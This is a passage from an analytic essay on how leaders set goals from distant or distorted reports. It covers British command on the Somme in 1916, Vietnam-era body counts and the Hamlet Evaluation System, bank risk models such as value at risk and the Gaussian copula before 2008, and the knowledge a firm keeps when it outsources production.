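| 8:32 | Nugent's chief staff officer asks X Corps whether the 107th Brigade may stay back. The corps refuses. |
| 8:48 | The leading troops take the fourth German line. |
| 9:15 | The 107th Brigade leaves Thiepval Wood to advance. |
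| 9:16 | Nugent's headquarters receives an order from the corps to hold the brigade back. |
| Shortly before 10:00 | Runners report that the fourth line has fallen. |
| 10:08 | The assault on the fifth line is due to begin. |

Nugent had thought for some time that his men would be destroyed if they went further without support on either side. The corps told him to continue because new attacks were under way on both sides, one at Thiepval and one by VIII Corps to the north. It reversed the order 44 minutes later, but the brigade had already been moving for a minute, according to Royal Irish's *107 Brigade Objective*. German fire had cut every telephone line the attackers had taken forward, and the runners arrived too late. Some men got into the fifth line and fought hand to hand before the Germans drove them out.

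News from the front took more than an hour to reach headquarters, and the order to stop did not arrive in time. But the wires between Nugent and the corps were working, and his superiors received his accurate warning promptly but did not change the plan soon enough. If the corps had agreed at 8:32 to halt the brigade, he would have had about 40 minutes to stop men who were still in the wood. The corps had a reason to refuse, since halting one brigade could have endangered the new attacks.

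Men at the front also found opportunities that headquarters did not use. A lieutenant discovered that a German trench in front of the neighbouring division was empty, but in the afternoon the corps sent part of its reserve straight at Thiepval village, where machine guns stopped it. At four o'clock Nugent learned that he could use this reserve brigade, but two of its four battalions were already committed to the attack on the village. Six companies set out to help his men at 7:18 p.m., but by then the Germans had retaken the position the companies were meant to reinforce.

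By ten that night, none of Nugent's men appeared to be left in the German trenches. At seven the next morning, observers on a ridge saw that some were still holding the first two lines, and Nugent sent help. His division lost about 5,500 men killed, wounded or missing in two days.

Higher commanders knew even less about the battle as a whole. At seven in the evening General Rawlinson, whose army was making the main British attack, estimated 16,000 casualties, according to WW2 Weapons' *Diary July 1, 1916*, an online chronology. Haig's diary for the next day, held by the National Library of Scotland, puts them at more than 40,000. The British had suffered 57,470 casualties. Anyone deciding that evening whether to continue the offensive would have thought casualties were little more than a quarter of the true number.

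### Did officers discourage bad news?

Better telephones would not have helped commanders who did not want to hear from their subordinates. Travers (1987), in *The Killing Ground*, blames a command culture in which officers were reluctant to bring Haig bad news or question his plans. *Tim Travers's Haig*, a summary of the book, describes the result as a "vacuum of leadership". If Travers is right, commanders did less harm by staying in châteaux than by surrounding themselves with people who agreed with them.

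Martin Samuels, who devotes a chapter of *Command or Control?* to Thiepval, thinks the German army fought better because its officers had a better idea of how to command. British commanders tended to rely on detailed plans and obedience. German commanders more often expected battle to be chaotic, so they told subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how.

Some British officers tried to copy the Germans but ended up with what Samuels calls "umpiring". According to *Understanding Command Approaches*, an umpiring commander states his aim, leaves the method to his subordinates and does not intervene, even when he can see what they are doing. In Sheridan's terms, he plans and monitors but does not intervene. He could be well informed and still let an attack fail. The German method also left execution to subordinates but did not require commanders to watch passively.

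The contrast between the armies was not absolute, as Samuels finds rigid officers in the German army and flexible ones in the British. After the disaster at Thiepval, X Corps gave Nugent fresh troops and wanted him to attack again that night. One of his brigadiers explained that the men would get lost in the dark and could not hold the position, even if they took it, while the Germans still had the village. Nugent agreed. The corps commander left the decision to the man on the spot, as Hayek would later recommend, and Nugent cancelled the attack. This shows that a British subordinate could report bad news and change a plan, though one such decision does not refute Travers or Samuels.

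### Generals killed at the front

Gary Sheffield and other historians, often called revisionists, think the château story is unfair to the generals. They point out that many generals visited the front, some died there, and the army they led fought much better by 1918. The Western Front Association's *Command and Control on the Western Front* reviews a collection of such work edited by Sheffield and Dan Todman.

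The most widely quoted figure, from Frank Davies and Graham Maddocks's book *Bloody Red Tabs*, is that 78 British and Commonwealth generals died as a result of combat operations. StrategyPage's *About those "Chateau Generals"* and Roads to the Great War (2024) both take the figure from this book, though they give different totals for generals who died from all causes (151 or 125). Artillery killed 34 of the 78, rifle or machine-gun fire killed 22, and none died in their headquarters.

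But 20 of the 78 died away from the Western Front. One was Lord Kitchener, the war minister, who drowned when his ship hit a mine on the way to Russia. The other 58 were about 4.6% of the 1,253 generals who served on the Western Front, whereas about 10% of all British and Commonwealth forces there died. At least 146 generals were wounded during the war.

The figure is good evidence that generals went forward, but weaker evidence that the people who planned battles understood the ground. Only three of the dead commanded corps, and only ten commanded divisions. Most of the others were brigadier-generals, who were closer to carrying out the plans and did not decide where the army would attack.

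A visit may also teach a general very little. CWGC's *In the Line of Duty* lists inspections and raising morale, as well as studying the ground, among the reasons for going forward. Brigadier-General John Gough, then Haig's second-in-command, was killed by a stray bullet in February 1915 when he went to the front to have lunch with officers of the Rifle Brigade. Haig noted in his diary in August 1914 that soldiers' boots were falling apart (National Library of Scotland, *Contrasting lifestyles*). That was useful to know, but it would not have helped him judge whether an attack could succeed.

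The revisionists' evidence about learning is more relevant. In early 1917 the army reorganised its infantry platoons because of its experience on the Somme. That summer, after an attack near Ypres, the commander of the 55th Division collected a report from the senior survivor of each platoon, who was sometimes a private. A researcher describes this in a comment on Defence-in-Depth's *Organizational Culture and Learning during the First World War* (2015), by the historian Robert Foley. The commander seems to have read every report himself, and he used them to draw up lessons for the whole division.

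Foley replied that such methods depended too much on individual commanders. What one British division learned often stayed there until late in the war, while German schools and standard reports spread new tactics through the whole army. British officers' contacts outside the army did help them develop the tank, which the Germans failed to match.

The generals were slower to learn when to stop an attack. Griffith, in *The Extent of Tactical Reform in the British Army*, criticises them for demanding attacks before their troops were ready and for repeating attacks that had just failed. He thinks they did not fully learn until 1918 to halt after two or three days, before the defenders recovered. This was a failure of goal-setting, and it lasted for years after generals began visiting the trenches.

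### How the Germans changed their defence

The Germans had a similar problem on the Somme. Erich von Falkenhayn, who directed their army until late August 1916, insisted on holding the front line whatever the losses. His commanders packed it with men, and British artillery killed them in large numbers. Some officers at the front and on his own staff already favoured a deeper defence, but Lupfer writes in *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (1981) that Falkenhayn neither understood nor encouraged the idea.

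Paul von Hindenburg replaced him, with Erich Ludendorff as his deputy and the dominant partner. Both came from the Eastern Front, where Ludendorff had won great victories, but he did not assume the same methods would work in France. He visited as many front-line units as he could and demanded accurate information, "not a favorable report made to order". Hermann von Kuhl, chief of staff of the army group on the Somme, sent officers forward to observe battles and made them fill in questionnaires when they returned. He also invited front-line officers to his headquarters, where they were reluctant to speak at first but gradually became frank.

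The German high command met at Cambrai on 8 September 1916 to begin revising its methods. Its staff compared reports that often contradicted each other. On 1 December they issued new instructions for commanders to hold the front thinly, place most of their strength further back and counter-attack once the enemy had advanced beyond the support of his own guns. The instructions also changed the goal of defence from keeping every metre of ground to exhausting the attacker while preserving German strength. By April 1917 the army had reorganised and trained to fight this way.

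This is better evidence about goal-setting than the number of generals killed, because information from front-line soldiers changed what their commanders asked them to do. It also suggests that distance mattered less than whether truthful reports arrived and could change the plan. Falkenhayn's staff already had much of the information, and Ludendorff used it. German generals were, if anything, less exposed than British ones. StrategyPage reports that a little over 3% of German generals died in combat, though that figure covers every front.

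But Ludendorff also visited the front, so we can't tell from his case how useful reports are without seeing for oneself. He was also new to the Western Front and had no past decisions there to defend. Lupfer relies heavily on the memoirs of officers who took part, who had reason to praise their own methods. Some front-line commanders resented the attention. Otto von Moser, a division commander, complained that staff officers misused the telephone to go behind commanders' backs.

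Lupfer also thinks German strategy was often flawed, even though the army adapted its tactics well. Ludendorff's informants could tell him that crowded trenches were wasting lives, which helped him choose a better way to defend them, but they could not tell him whether Germany could win the war.

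## McNamara, Vietnam and running a war by reported numbers

American commanders in Vietnam had more reports than anyone could digest, whereas British generals on the Somme had often lacked news from the front. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted figures on everything, and the American headquarters in Saigon sent them every month. The United States was trying to preserve a non-communist South Vietnam that could survive without American troops. Critics say its leaders lost sight of this aim because they ran the war by numbers, above all the count of enemy dead.

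### Attrition and the crossover point

In most earlier wars, the position of the front line on a map showed who was winning. South Vietnam had no front line. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents, lived among the rural population and fought alongside regular troops from North Vietnam. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army tried to measure its progress, reports that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, compared guerrillas to termites eating away at a house and large enemy units to "bully boys" waiting outside with crowbars. In his view, American troops had to keep the large units away before the South Vietnamese could deal with the guerrillas.

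In February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave Westmoreland his goals for the year. He was to increase the population living in secure areas by 10%, the critical roads and railways open by 20%, and the destruction of enemy bases by 30%. By the end of the year he was also to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men in the field. Westmoreland gave this last goal the highest priority.

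An enemy force shrinks only when it loses men faster than it replaces them. The Americans called the moment when this starts to happen the crossover point, and reaching it was their main military goal for the next two years. Westmoreland's chief intelligence officer concluded that "to obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

Enemy recruitment was harder to observe than enemy losses, because recruits joined in villages or came down from the North. American estimates of enemy strength were usually well below the true figure, and the CIA and military intelligence disagreed about which part-time fighters to include. In a November 1967 speech quoted by Moise, Westmoreland said that Vietcong units could "no longer fill their ranks from the South". About two months later, the communists attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. They suffered a severe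 military defeat, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War*, the attrition strategy lost whatever credibility it still had.

### How units produced the body count

After a fight, units reported how many enemy dead they had found, and each headquarters added up the reports from below. According to Daddis, errors arose because two units might count the same body, thick jungle hid others, and officers filled the gaps with estimates. In early 1966 the 1st Cavalry Division fought for 41 days in an operation called Masher, later renamed White Wing. The division reported 1,342 enemy killed, and its commander estimated that it had killed another 1,746.

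Officers also had a personal reason to report high numbers. Douglas Kinnard, a political scientist and retired brigadier general, had worked on operations analysis at the Saigon headquarters. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts that he once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Vietcong were getting harder to find. The general replied that "brigade commanders aren't", implying that commanders could be replaced.

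In 1974 Kinnard sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 64% completed it. Jones (2026) gives the results.

| Subject | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Body counts | "Often inflated" | 61% |
| Kill ratio (enemy dead per American dead) | Misleading as an estimate of progress | 55% |
| Search-and-destroy tactics | Not sound, or sound only at first | 58% |
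| The war's objectives | Not as clear as they might have been, or rather fuzzy | 68% |

One general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes another, who wrote that many commanders made false reports to avoid losing their posts. These men had little to gain by admitting this, though they answered anonymously and after the last American combat troops had left. The survey shows that they distrusted the counts, but not how wrong the counts were. The overall total may even have been about right, because many communist soldiers died where nobody on the American side could count them.

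### When a better score makes things worse

Suppose an enemy force loses 100 men a month and recruits 150, so it grows by 50. American units inflate their reports of enemy losses by 60%. Headquarters sees 160 losses against 150 replacements and concludes that it has passed the crossover point. It expects the force to shrink by 120 men over the next year, but the force grows by 600.

Honest reports would correct this mistake, but the strategy might still fail. Suppose headquarters receives accurate counts and orders more attacks. Enemy losses rise from 100 a month to 140, so every unit's score improves by 40%. But the attacks also destroy villages, and angry villagers join the insurgents, which raises recruitment from 150 a month to 210. The insurgent force now grows by 70 men a month instead of 50, and the government has lost villages whose support it needed.

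Masher partly fit this pattern. The division was ordered to destroy enemy units, make government posts safer and prepare for the government to regain control of the population. Daddis finds that its units concentrated on the first. One brigade reported killing 40 of the enemy for every man it lost. The fighting destroyed 15 hamlets. The Americans and their allies had no troops to spare to secure the area afterwards, and the Vietcong moved back in. Escobar, in a thesis for the US Army's staff college, argues that attrition in 1967 likewise made the countryside less secure and alienated its people.

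The body count was a proxy, a measure people use when they can't easily measure what they want. It stood in for enemy losses, which stood in for the enemy's ability to keep fighting, which stood in for the survival of South Vietnam's government. Better counting could only make the body count a more accurate measure of enemy losses. Once a proxy becomes the target, people also start acting to raise it, whether or not that serves the original aim.

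Westmoreland chose attrition at least partly for military reasons. He wanted to deal with large enemy units first, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. The historian Erik Villard, writing for HistoryNet, argues that Westmoreland never pursued attrition to the exclusion of other methods. But Washington kept asking for signs of progress, and commanders could produce a body count after every battle, while a village's loyalty might take years to win and was hard to put in a report. Daddis describes an informal hierarchy in which figures on roads, secure areas and civic projects came to seem secondary.

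### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the Americans introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure what was happening in the villages. Each month, an American adviser in every district graded its hamlets from A (completely under government control) to E, with a separate category for hamlets the Vietcong controlled. The form covered 35 topics, including attacks, Vietcong political activity, local defences, schools, health care and public works. Staff in Saigon compiled the results by computer.

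The army paid for an independent test of the system. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports interviews with advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of those districts, Vietnamese students also questioned 543 residents and 66 local officials across 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades.

| Advisers' grades compared with | Correlation |
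|---|---|
| Residents' accounts, all topics | .07 |
| Hamlet chiefs' accounts, all topics | .35 |
| Hamlet chiefs' accounts, security | .53 |
| Hamlet chiefs' accounts, development | .30 |

With a correlation of .07, residents' answers were almost no help in predicting the adviser's grade. This does not prove the advisers wrong, because the researchers usually interviewed only five to seven people in a hamlet, and residents could not comment on more than half the topics. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was reasonably reliable for following trends in security, but less so for development.

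Advisers often graded places they had not seen. Of the 11 who considered their district insecure, seven had visited fewer than 60% of its hamlets. More than half of all the advisers spoke no Vietnamese, and three-quarters used the Vietnamese district chief as a source, although he had an obvious interest in how his district looked. The researchers also had difficulty with access. They interviewed nobody in hamlets graded E or under Vietcong control, so they could not test the grades where the government was weakest.

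Some advisers complained that the form had no place to record whether people were loyal to the government. It mostly covered what the government was doing, so a new government school could raise a hamlet's grade, while a good Catholic school might not. In a review of Daddis's later book, Crane (2012) writes that the army's wider assessment system "mistook effort for progress".

Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers deliberately inflated their grades. Grades did not rise steadily during an adviser's time in a district, and only one adviser said he considered how his superior would react. Provincial staff said they did not use the grades to judge advisers' performance. This suggests that the false body counts resulted more from the rewards attached to them than from numerical reporting itself. But even an honest grade was little use for judging popular support if the form did not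 cover it.

### The McNamara fallacy

The opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich named the "McNamara fallacy" in a 1971 speech to marketing executives. He described four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes.
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number, which is misleading.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is unimportant, which he called blindness.
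4. Say that it does not exist, which he called suicide.

A story about McNamara fits these steps closely. In 1962 he was drawing up a list of measures for the war when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese people, and McNamara erased it because he could not measure it.

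Yankelovich said that business and government had rightly celebrated McNamara's methods, and he did not oppose measurement itself. His four steps don't fit the later war as well as they fit the story, because the Saigon headquarters collected figures on security, economic projects and eventually even popular attitudes. Daddis thinks it measured so much that it "measured nothing", because few officers asked which figures mattered or looked for trends in them. If he is right, most officers would have ignored Lansdale's x-factor even if it had been added to the list.

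### Distance, bad measures or refusal to act

A supervisor who goes to see the work may still hear only what he has taught people to tell him. McNamara visited Vietnam often but still misunderstood the war, because his preferences shaped what people told him there. The journalist David Halberstam described a briefing at Da Nang in 1965, where a Marine colonel was explaining the local situation until McNamara interrupted and restated it in statistics. The colonel immediately switched to numbers and percentages, and McNamara later praised him as one of the finest officers he had met.

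Officers much closer to the fighting also trusted the body count. General William DePuy commanded much of Operation Attleboro, a battle near the Cambodian border in late 1966, and was very satisfied with a reported 1,016 enemy casualties. The Vietcong withdrew towards Cambodia and came back when he left. The losses were real, since the enemy division later needed replacements to rebuild its regiments, according to HistoryNet's *In the war's biggest operation, Westmoreland won his 'big unit' campaign*. But they had not broken the Vietcong's political hold on the province. Many American commanders had plenty of experience of fighting, but they had gained it in a different kind of war, in the Second World War and Korea, where destroying enemy units did bring victory closer.

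Daddis puts more weight on bad measures. He argues that they arose because few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency and because the army never agreed on a strategy. The army had not settled whether the main threat was the North Vietnamese army or the Vietcong's hold on villages, so nobody could say which numbers should guide decisions. McNamara's habits were therefore only part of the problem. Crane notes that the team that wrote new American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006, long after McNamara had left, found choosing measures its hardest task.

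Yet the existing figures were good enough to cast doubt on attrition. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, and Thomas Thayer, who led its work on Vietnam, used field reports to show that the enemy started most firefights. It could therefore fight less when its losses grew too high, and sending more American troops would not force it past the crossover point. The CIA had also predicted that the enemy would avoid big battles to limit its losses, according to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site.

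McNamara had doubts even before he endorsed the goal of matching the enemy's replacements. Less than two months earlier, at a White House meeting in December 1965, President Lyndon Johnson asked him if it was true that no military action could guarantee victory. "That's right," McNamara replied. "We have been too optimistic."

The third explanation, refusal to act on what was known, therefore fits McNamara better than ignorance does. Johnson, who had the final say over goals, was committed to a non-communist South Vietnam, and Daddis judges that McNamara's doubts were not forceful enough to change his mind. But it is easier to know that a strategy is likely to fail than to know what to do instead. Someone who understood village politics might have proposed a better goal, so distance may have done more to hinder the search for alternatives than to keep McNamara from seeing that attrition was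 in trouble.

Replacing the goal-setter did not solve the problem either. General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland in 1968, thought the right measure was the population's security rather than the body count. Daddis reports that Abrams never revised the headquarters' measurement system, and that in June 1972, shortly before he left, his staff were still briefing from much the same list of statistics.

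## Bank executives, boards and risk models before 2008

A large bank holds far more positions than its chief executive can examine, so, like McNamara, he depends on summaries. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, value at risk and credit ratings were two of the most important. Boards relied partly on these figures to set growth goals and risk limits. Several banks then lost tens of billions of dollars on securities with the highest rating.

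### Value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on a given percentage of days. If a trading desk has a one-day value at risk of $10 million at 99%, the bank expects it to lose more than that on only one day in a hundred. The measure puts bonds, currencies and shares on a single scale, so executives can compare desks and give each one a limit. But it does not measure how much more than $10 million the desk could lose on that one day.

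Suppose a desk earns $1 million on 99.5% of days and loses $1 billion on the rest. Its bad days are rarer than one in a hundred, so its value at risk at 99% shows no loss at all. Its average daily result is

0.995 × $1 million − 0.005 × $1,000 million = −$4.005 million,

or about minus $4 million. In a year of 250 trading days, the desk still has a 29% chance of avoiding a bad day altogether and reporting a profit of $250 million. A chief executive who told every desk to earn as much as it could within its limit would be telling this one to grow.

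Banks also estimated value at risk from past prices, and the years before 2007 had been calm. In the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), regulators from five countries compared 11 large financial firms. Most firms' value at risk rose by 30 to 80% when they recalculated it with newer data. In the third quarter of 2007, firms had between two and 16 days when losses exceeded their value at risk. At a 99% confidence level, a firm should expect less than one such day in a quarter.

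### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Banks bundled subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) into securities and sold them in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the next one loses money only after the lowest has lost all its value. Banks then bundled the middle tranches of many such securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced those as well. The safest slice of a CDO, the super-senior tranche, would lose money only if a large part of the pool failed.

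That depends mostly on whether the assets fail together. The Gaussian copula is a family of models for estimating this, and MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace its history. A common version works like this:

1. Estimate each asset's chance of default, say 2%.
2. Draw one random number for the state of the economy and another for each asset, all from the bell-shaped normal distribution.
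3. Combine the two into a score for each asset. The higher the correlation, the more weight the economy gets.
4. Count an asset as defaulting if its score is so low that it would come up only 2% of the time.
5. Repeat this many thousands of times and record how often each tranche loses money.

Oldrich Vasicek, who developed the first such model in finance, found a formula for a very large pool of similar loans. If each loan has a probability *p* of default and the correlation is ρ, the chance that no more than a share *x* of them default is

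Φ( [√(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(*x*) − Φ⁻¹(*p*)] / √ρ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Average share of loans that default | Chance that more than 10% default | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 5.2% | 2.0% |

The expected loss on the whole pool is the same in every row. But for a tranche that starts losing money when 20% of the loans default, the risk is more than 500 times higher in the last row than in the first.

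Nobody had good data for estimating the correlation between mortgage securities. In a companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L*, MacKenzie and Spears report that the rating agencies relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of loan, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. The agencies took their default rates from a period when American house prices had risen almost continuously. When prices fell, huge numbers of mortgages and the securities built on them failed together.

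The copula affected the prices of mortgage CDOs mainly through these ratings. Barnes (2010), who testified about market risk management at Citigroup, said the bank valued its super-senior tranches by comparing them with similar AAA tranches that had recently come to market. If every buyer trusted the ratings too much, the bank could not detect the mistake this way.

### Modellers who knew the copula's faults

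Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed the copula for much of the crisis. He wrote that the managers who could have intervened did not understand the modellers' arguments, and that banks were making too much money to stop. MacKenzie and Spears found that the modellers were far from naive. Five of those they interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the copula, and four were critical. One called it "fundamentally flawed". A single correlation should have fitted every tranche of a CDO, but modellers always had to use a higher one for the super-senior tranche than for the middle ones.

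They kept using the copula because everyone else did. Accountants and risk controllers used it to check traders' valuations and hedges. If a ten-year deal passed those checks, the trader could book the expected profit immediately and collect a bonus on it. A trader with a better model might have lost money for years before market prices moved to match it. Explaining the copula's faults to the chief executive would not have changed this.

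These modellers mostly worked on CDOs of company debt, where a bank might lose a billion dollars. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments often handled with much less modelling. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare. Investors who bought the middle tranches of mortgage securities had traditionally examined the loans carefully, but demand from CDOs displaced them. The traders had left that work to the rating agencies, so they too had lost direct knowledge of the mortgages.

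Others understood the ratings well enough to exploit them. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used software to find the highest-yielding assets that would still let a CDO have a large AAA tranche. The market generally considers the highest-yielding assets the riskiest.

### UBS

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. In its report to shareholders, UBS blamed inattention, overconfidence and poor procedures, according to the trade-press article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's findings and concluded that UBS did not know the extent or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

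About half the loss came from super-senior tranches. They paid too little interest to attract outside investors, so UBS's CDO desk kept them and held about $50 billion when the crisis began. UBS lent its desks money cheaply, and the CDO desk earned the small difference between the interest on the tranches and the interest it paid UBS. If that margin was a tenth of one percent, $50 billion would have earned $50 million a year. UBS lost $21.7 billion on these tranches, so the desk resembled the imaginary one with no value at risk.

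UBS's senior managers could not see the bank's super-senior position in their reports. The bank's risk system treated super-senior tranches as adding nothing to value at risk. The reports also left out any position that the bank had hedged, even if the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4% of losses. If a $1 billion position fell by 30%, such a hedge would cover $20 million to $40 million of the $300 million loss.

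This was a failure of goal-setting as well as monitoring. UBS's board wanted the investment bank to overtake its competitors but also to limit risk. The bank repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits, which shows that its leaders were cautious about risks they could see. Super-senior tranches seemed to offer growth without risk, which hid the conflict between the two goals.

The people doing the work did not understand the danger much better. UBS's CDO desk kept more super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, and its managers considered asking for higher limits to hold still more. The bank's own researchers were publishing evidence that the subprime market was worsening, but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. An executive who spent a week with the desk would probably have been reassured.

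One warning did reach a senior risk committee. Internal auditors analysing losses at the bank's in-house hedge fund pointed out that an AAA-rated CDO could lose value much more suddenly than other AAA securities. The committee asked for a detailed study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bigger bonuses. It relied partly on the bank's own inquiry, and it acknowledged that regulators had missed the danger too.

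### Citigroup and AIG

Citigroup said its exposure was $55 billion. In written questions to the bank's former executives, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which investigated the crisis for the US government, noted that this included $27 billion in "liquidity and par puts". A liquidity put is a promise to buy a security back if its holder can't sell it elsewhere. Citigroup appeared to have passed the risk to investors, but it would have to take the risk back if they couldn't find other buyers.

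Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until November 2007, testified that he had not known that his traders had decided to keep super-senior tranches, according to Salon's *Rubin says he learned late of Citi's risky bets* (2010). He also doubted that knowing would have helped. HousingWire quotes him as saying that $40 billion of AAA securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention". A fuller report would have been little use to Prince if he trusted the rating. He also needed to know enough about CDOs to ask what might make an AAA tranche fail.

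Robert Rubin, who chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board, had spent 25 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and helped to run it. He said he learned of the $43 billion position only in September 2007. "You really are depending on the people who are there to tell you," he told the inquiry, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The inquiry's chairman told him he had been either "pulling the levers or asleep at the switch". Rubin could not have known from experience what was on Citigroup's books. Both men were defending their records, and may have found it easier to admit ignorance than to admit accepting the risk.

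The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps on super-senior tranches, promising to cover losses if a tranche defaulted in return for regular premiums. Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as security if the tranche's market price fell, even if nothing had defaulted. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG's senior managers were ignorant of the terms and risks of its $79 billion in mortgage-related derivatives. They could not have foreseen the demands for cash from a forecast of defaults alone, however accurate. They also needed to know the contracts' terms, which they could have learned without selling swaps themselves.

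### Firms that did better

The Senior Supervisors Group found that managers at some firms had raised concerns with their superiors by the summer of 2006, up to a year before others did. This gave those firms time to sell or hedge before doing so became expensive. Firms that avoided large losses tended to distrust credit ratings and to have their own staff examine the underlying assets. They used several measures of risk, sometimes including the size of a position before subtracting hedges. Some noticed rising defaults in their consumer lending businesses and cut back on CDOs. When they were unsure what a security was worth, some sold a small amount of it to find out.

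At some weaker firms, information arrived late or distorted after passing through several layers of management. The regulators also found that firms with large unexpected losses had often been under pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading position in the market.

Executives at Goldman Sachs acted on a warning about the bank's mortgage business. In December 2006 an index linked to subprime mortgage securities fell. Goldman lowered its own valuations to match, so its mortgage desk began to report daily losses. After a run of losses, analysts sent the chief financial officer and chief risk officer a report on the main risks in the mortgage business. The next day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Spreading Subprime Worries*, executives decided to get "closer to home", meaning to reduce the bank's exposure. By February 2007, Goldman's net bet against mortgage securities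 had reached about $10 billion, according to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

These executives also relied on a number, the desk's daily profit or loss, and could learn from it without trading mortgages themselves. The number was useful because Goldman updated its valuations when market prices changed, while some other firms kept valuing super-senior tranches at or near face value. The executives asked about the losses while they were still small. The case supports the view that good reporting can keep goal-setters competent if they know which changes to ask about.

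Goldman's success came partly at other people's expense. It used a CDO called Hudson to transfer some of its risk to investors, and the Senate report accused it of putting its own interests before its clients'. The wider comparison also has a weakness, because the regulators looked for explanations after they knew which firms had done well by the end of 2007, and some of those firms may simply have been lucky.

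### Whether leaders misunderstood the risk or accepted it

The Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms did not fully recognise the growing risks in time. Others recognised them and either reduced or accepted them, so ignorance cannot explain every loss.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed slightly better then, but much worse during it. If ignorance had been the main problem, these banks should have done better. In a 2010 version of the paper, Minton and colleagues found that the link with poor performance in the crisis was stronger at larger banks. They think the experts supported taking more risk. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional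 Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German cooperative banks and also found that more expertise went with more risk but no better performance. They suspect that overconfidence was the reason.

Neither study shows that the experts caused the risk-taking, since banks that planned to take more risk may have recruited more experts. A director can also know a lot about finance without ever having valued a CDO. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms that avoided large losses had executives with capital markets experience, which some executives at the weaker firms lacked. This does not necessarily conflict with the two studies, because executives deal with a bank's business every day and outside directors do not.

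In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), the economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank chief executives had not sold shares in anticipation of the crisis and lost a great deal of money as a result. Banks whose chief executives had interests more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. These findings make it unlikely that most chief executives saw the disaster coming. They may still have knowingly taken a smaller risk, and those who had already collected years of bonuses could afford to lose money on their shares.

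Leaders may therefore have accepted risk deliberately while badly misjudging how much they were taking. In Vasicek's formula, the chance that more than a fifth of the loans default is about 1 in 28,000 if the correlation is 0.1, and about 1 in 50 if it is 0.5. A board might reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, but it would have to know that the difference depended on someone's estimate of the correlation.

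## Whether firms that outsource production can still specify it

A car maker that stops making its own brakes and buys them instead still has to specify what they must do, how much they may weigh and where they must fit. It has to judge whether a low bid is realistic and make the brakes work with the suspension and the electronics. It also has to notice when a new kind of brake would make a better car possible.

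A specification is a goal, since the buyer decides what a part must achieve and the supplier decides how. It is only a subgoal in Sheridan's sense, because someone has already decided to build the car that the part goes into. Even so, research on outsourcing comes closer to studying goal-setting than most research on pilots or doctors does.

### Firms that know more than they make

A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. They pointed to earlier research in which firms that did their own research and development made better use of outside information, though those firms may simply have had better engineers. If the argument is right, a car maker that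 stops learning about brakes also becomes worse at learning from brake suppliers, and may not recognise an improvement when a supplier offers one.

Companies that build jet engines buy parts of the control system, which regulates the engine's fuel supply, from suppliers. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, found that these companies need to know more than they use in their own production. They need the extra knowledge when some of a product's technologies advance faster than others, as digital electronics did, and when changing one part can affect another in ways nobody predicted.

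Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers kept up their knowledge of component technologies as well as their general knowledge of how the parts fit together. He argued that they had to understand how a component works inside in order to specify, assess, test and integrate it. Case studies like these can show what knowledge engine makers kept, but not how much worse they would have done without it.

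### Japanese car makers and their suppliers

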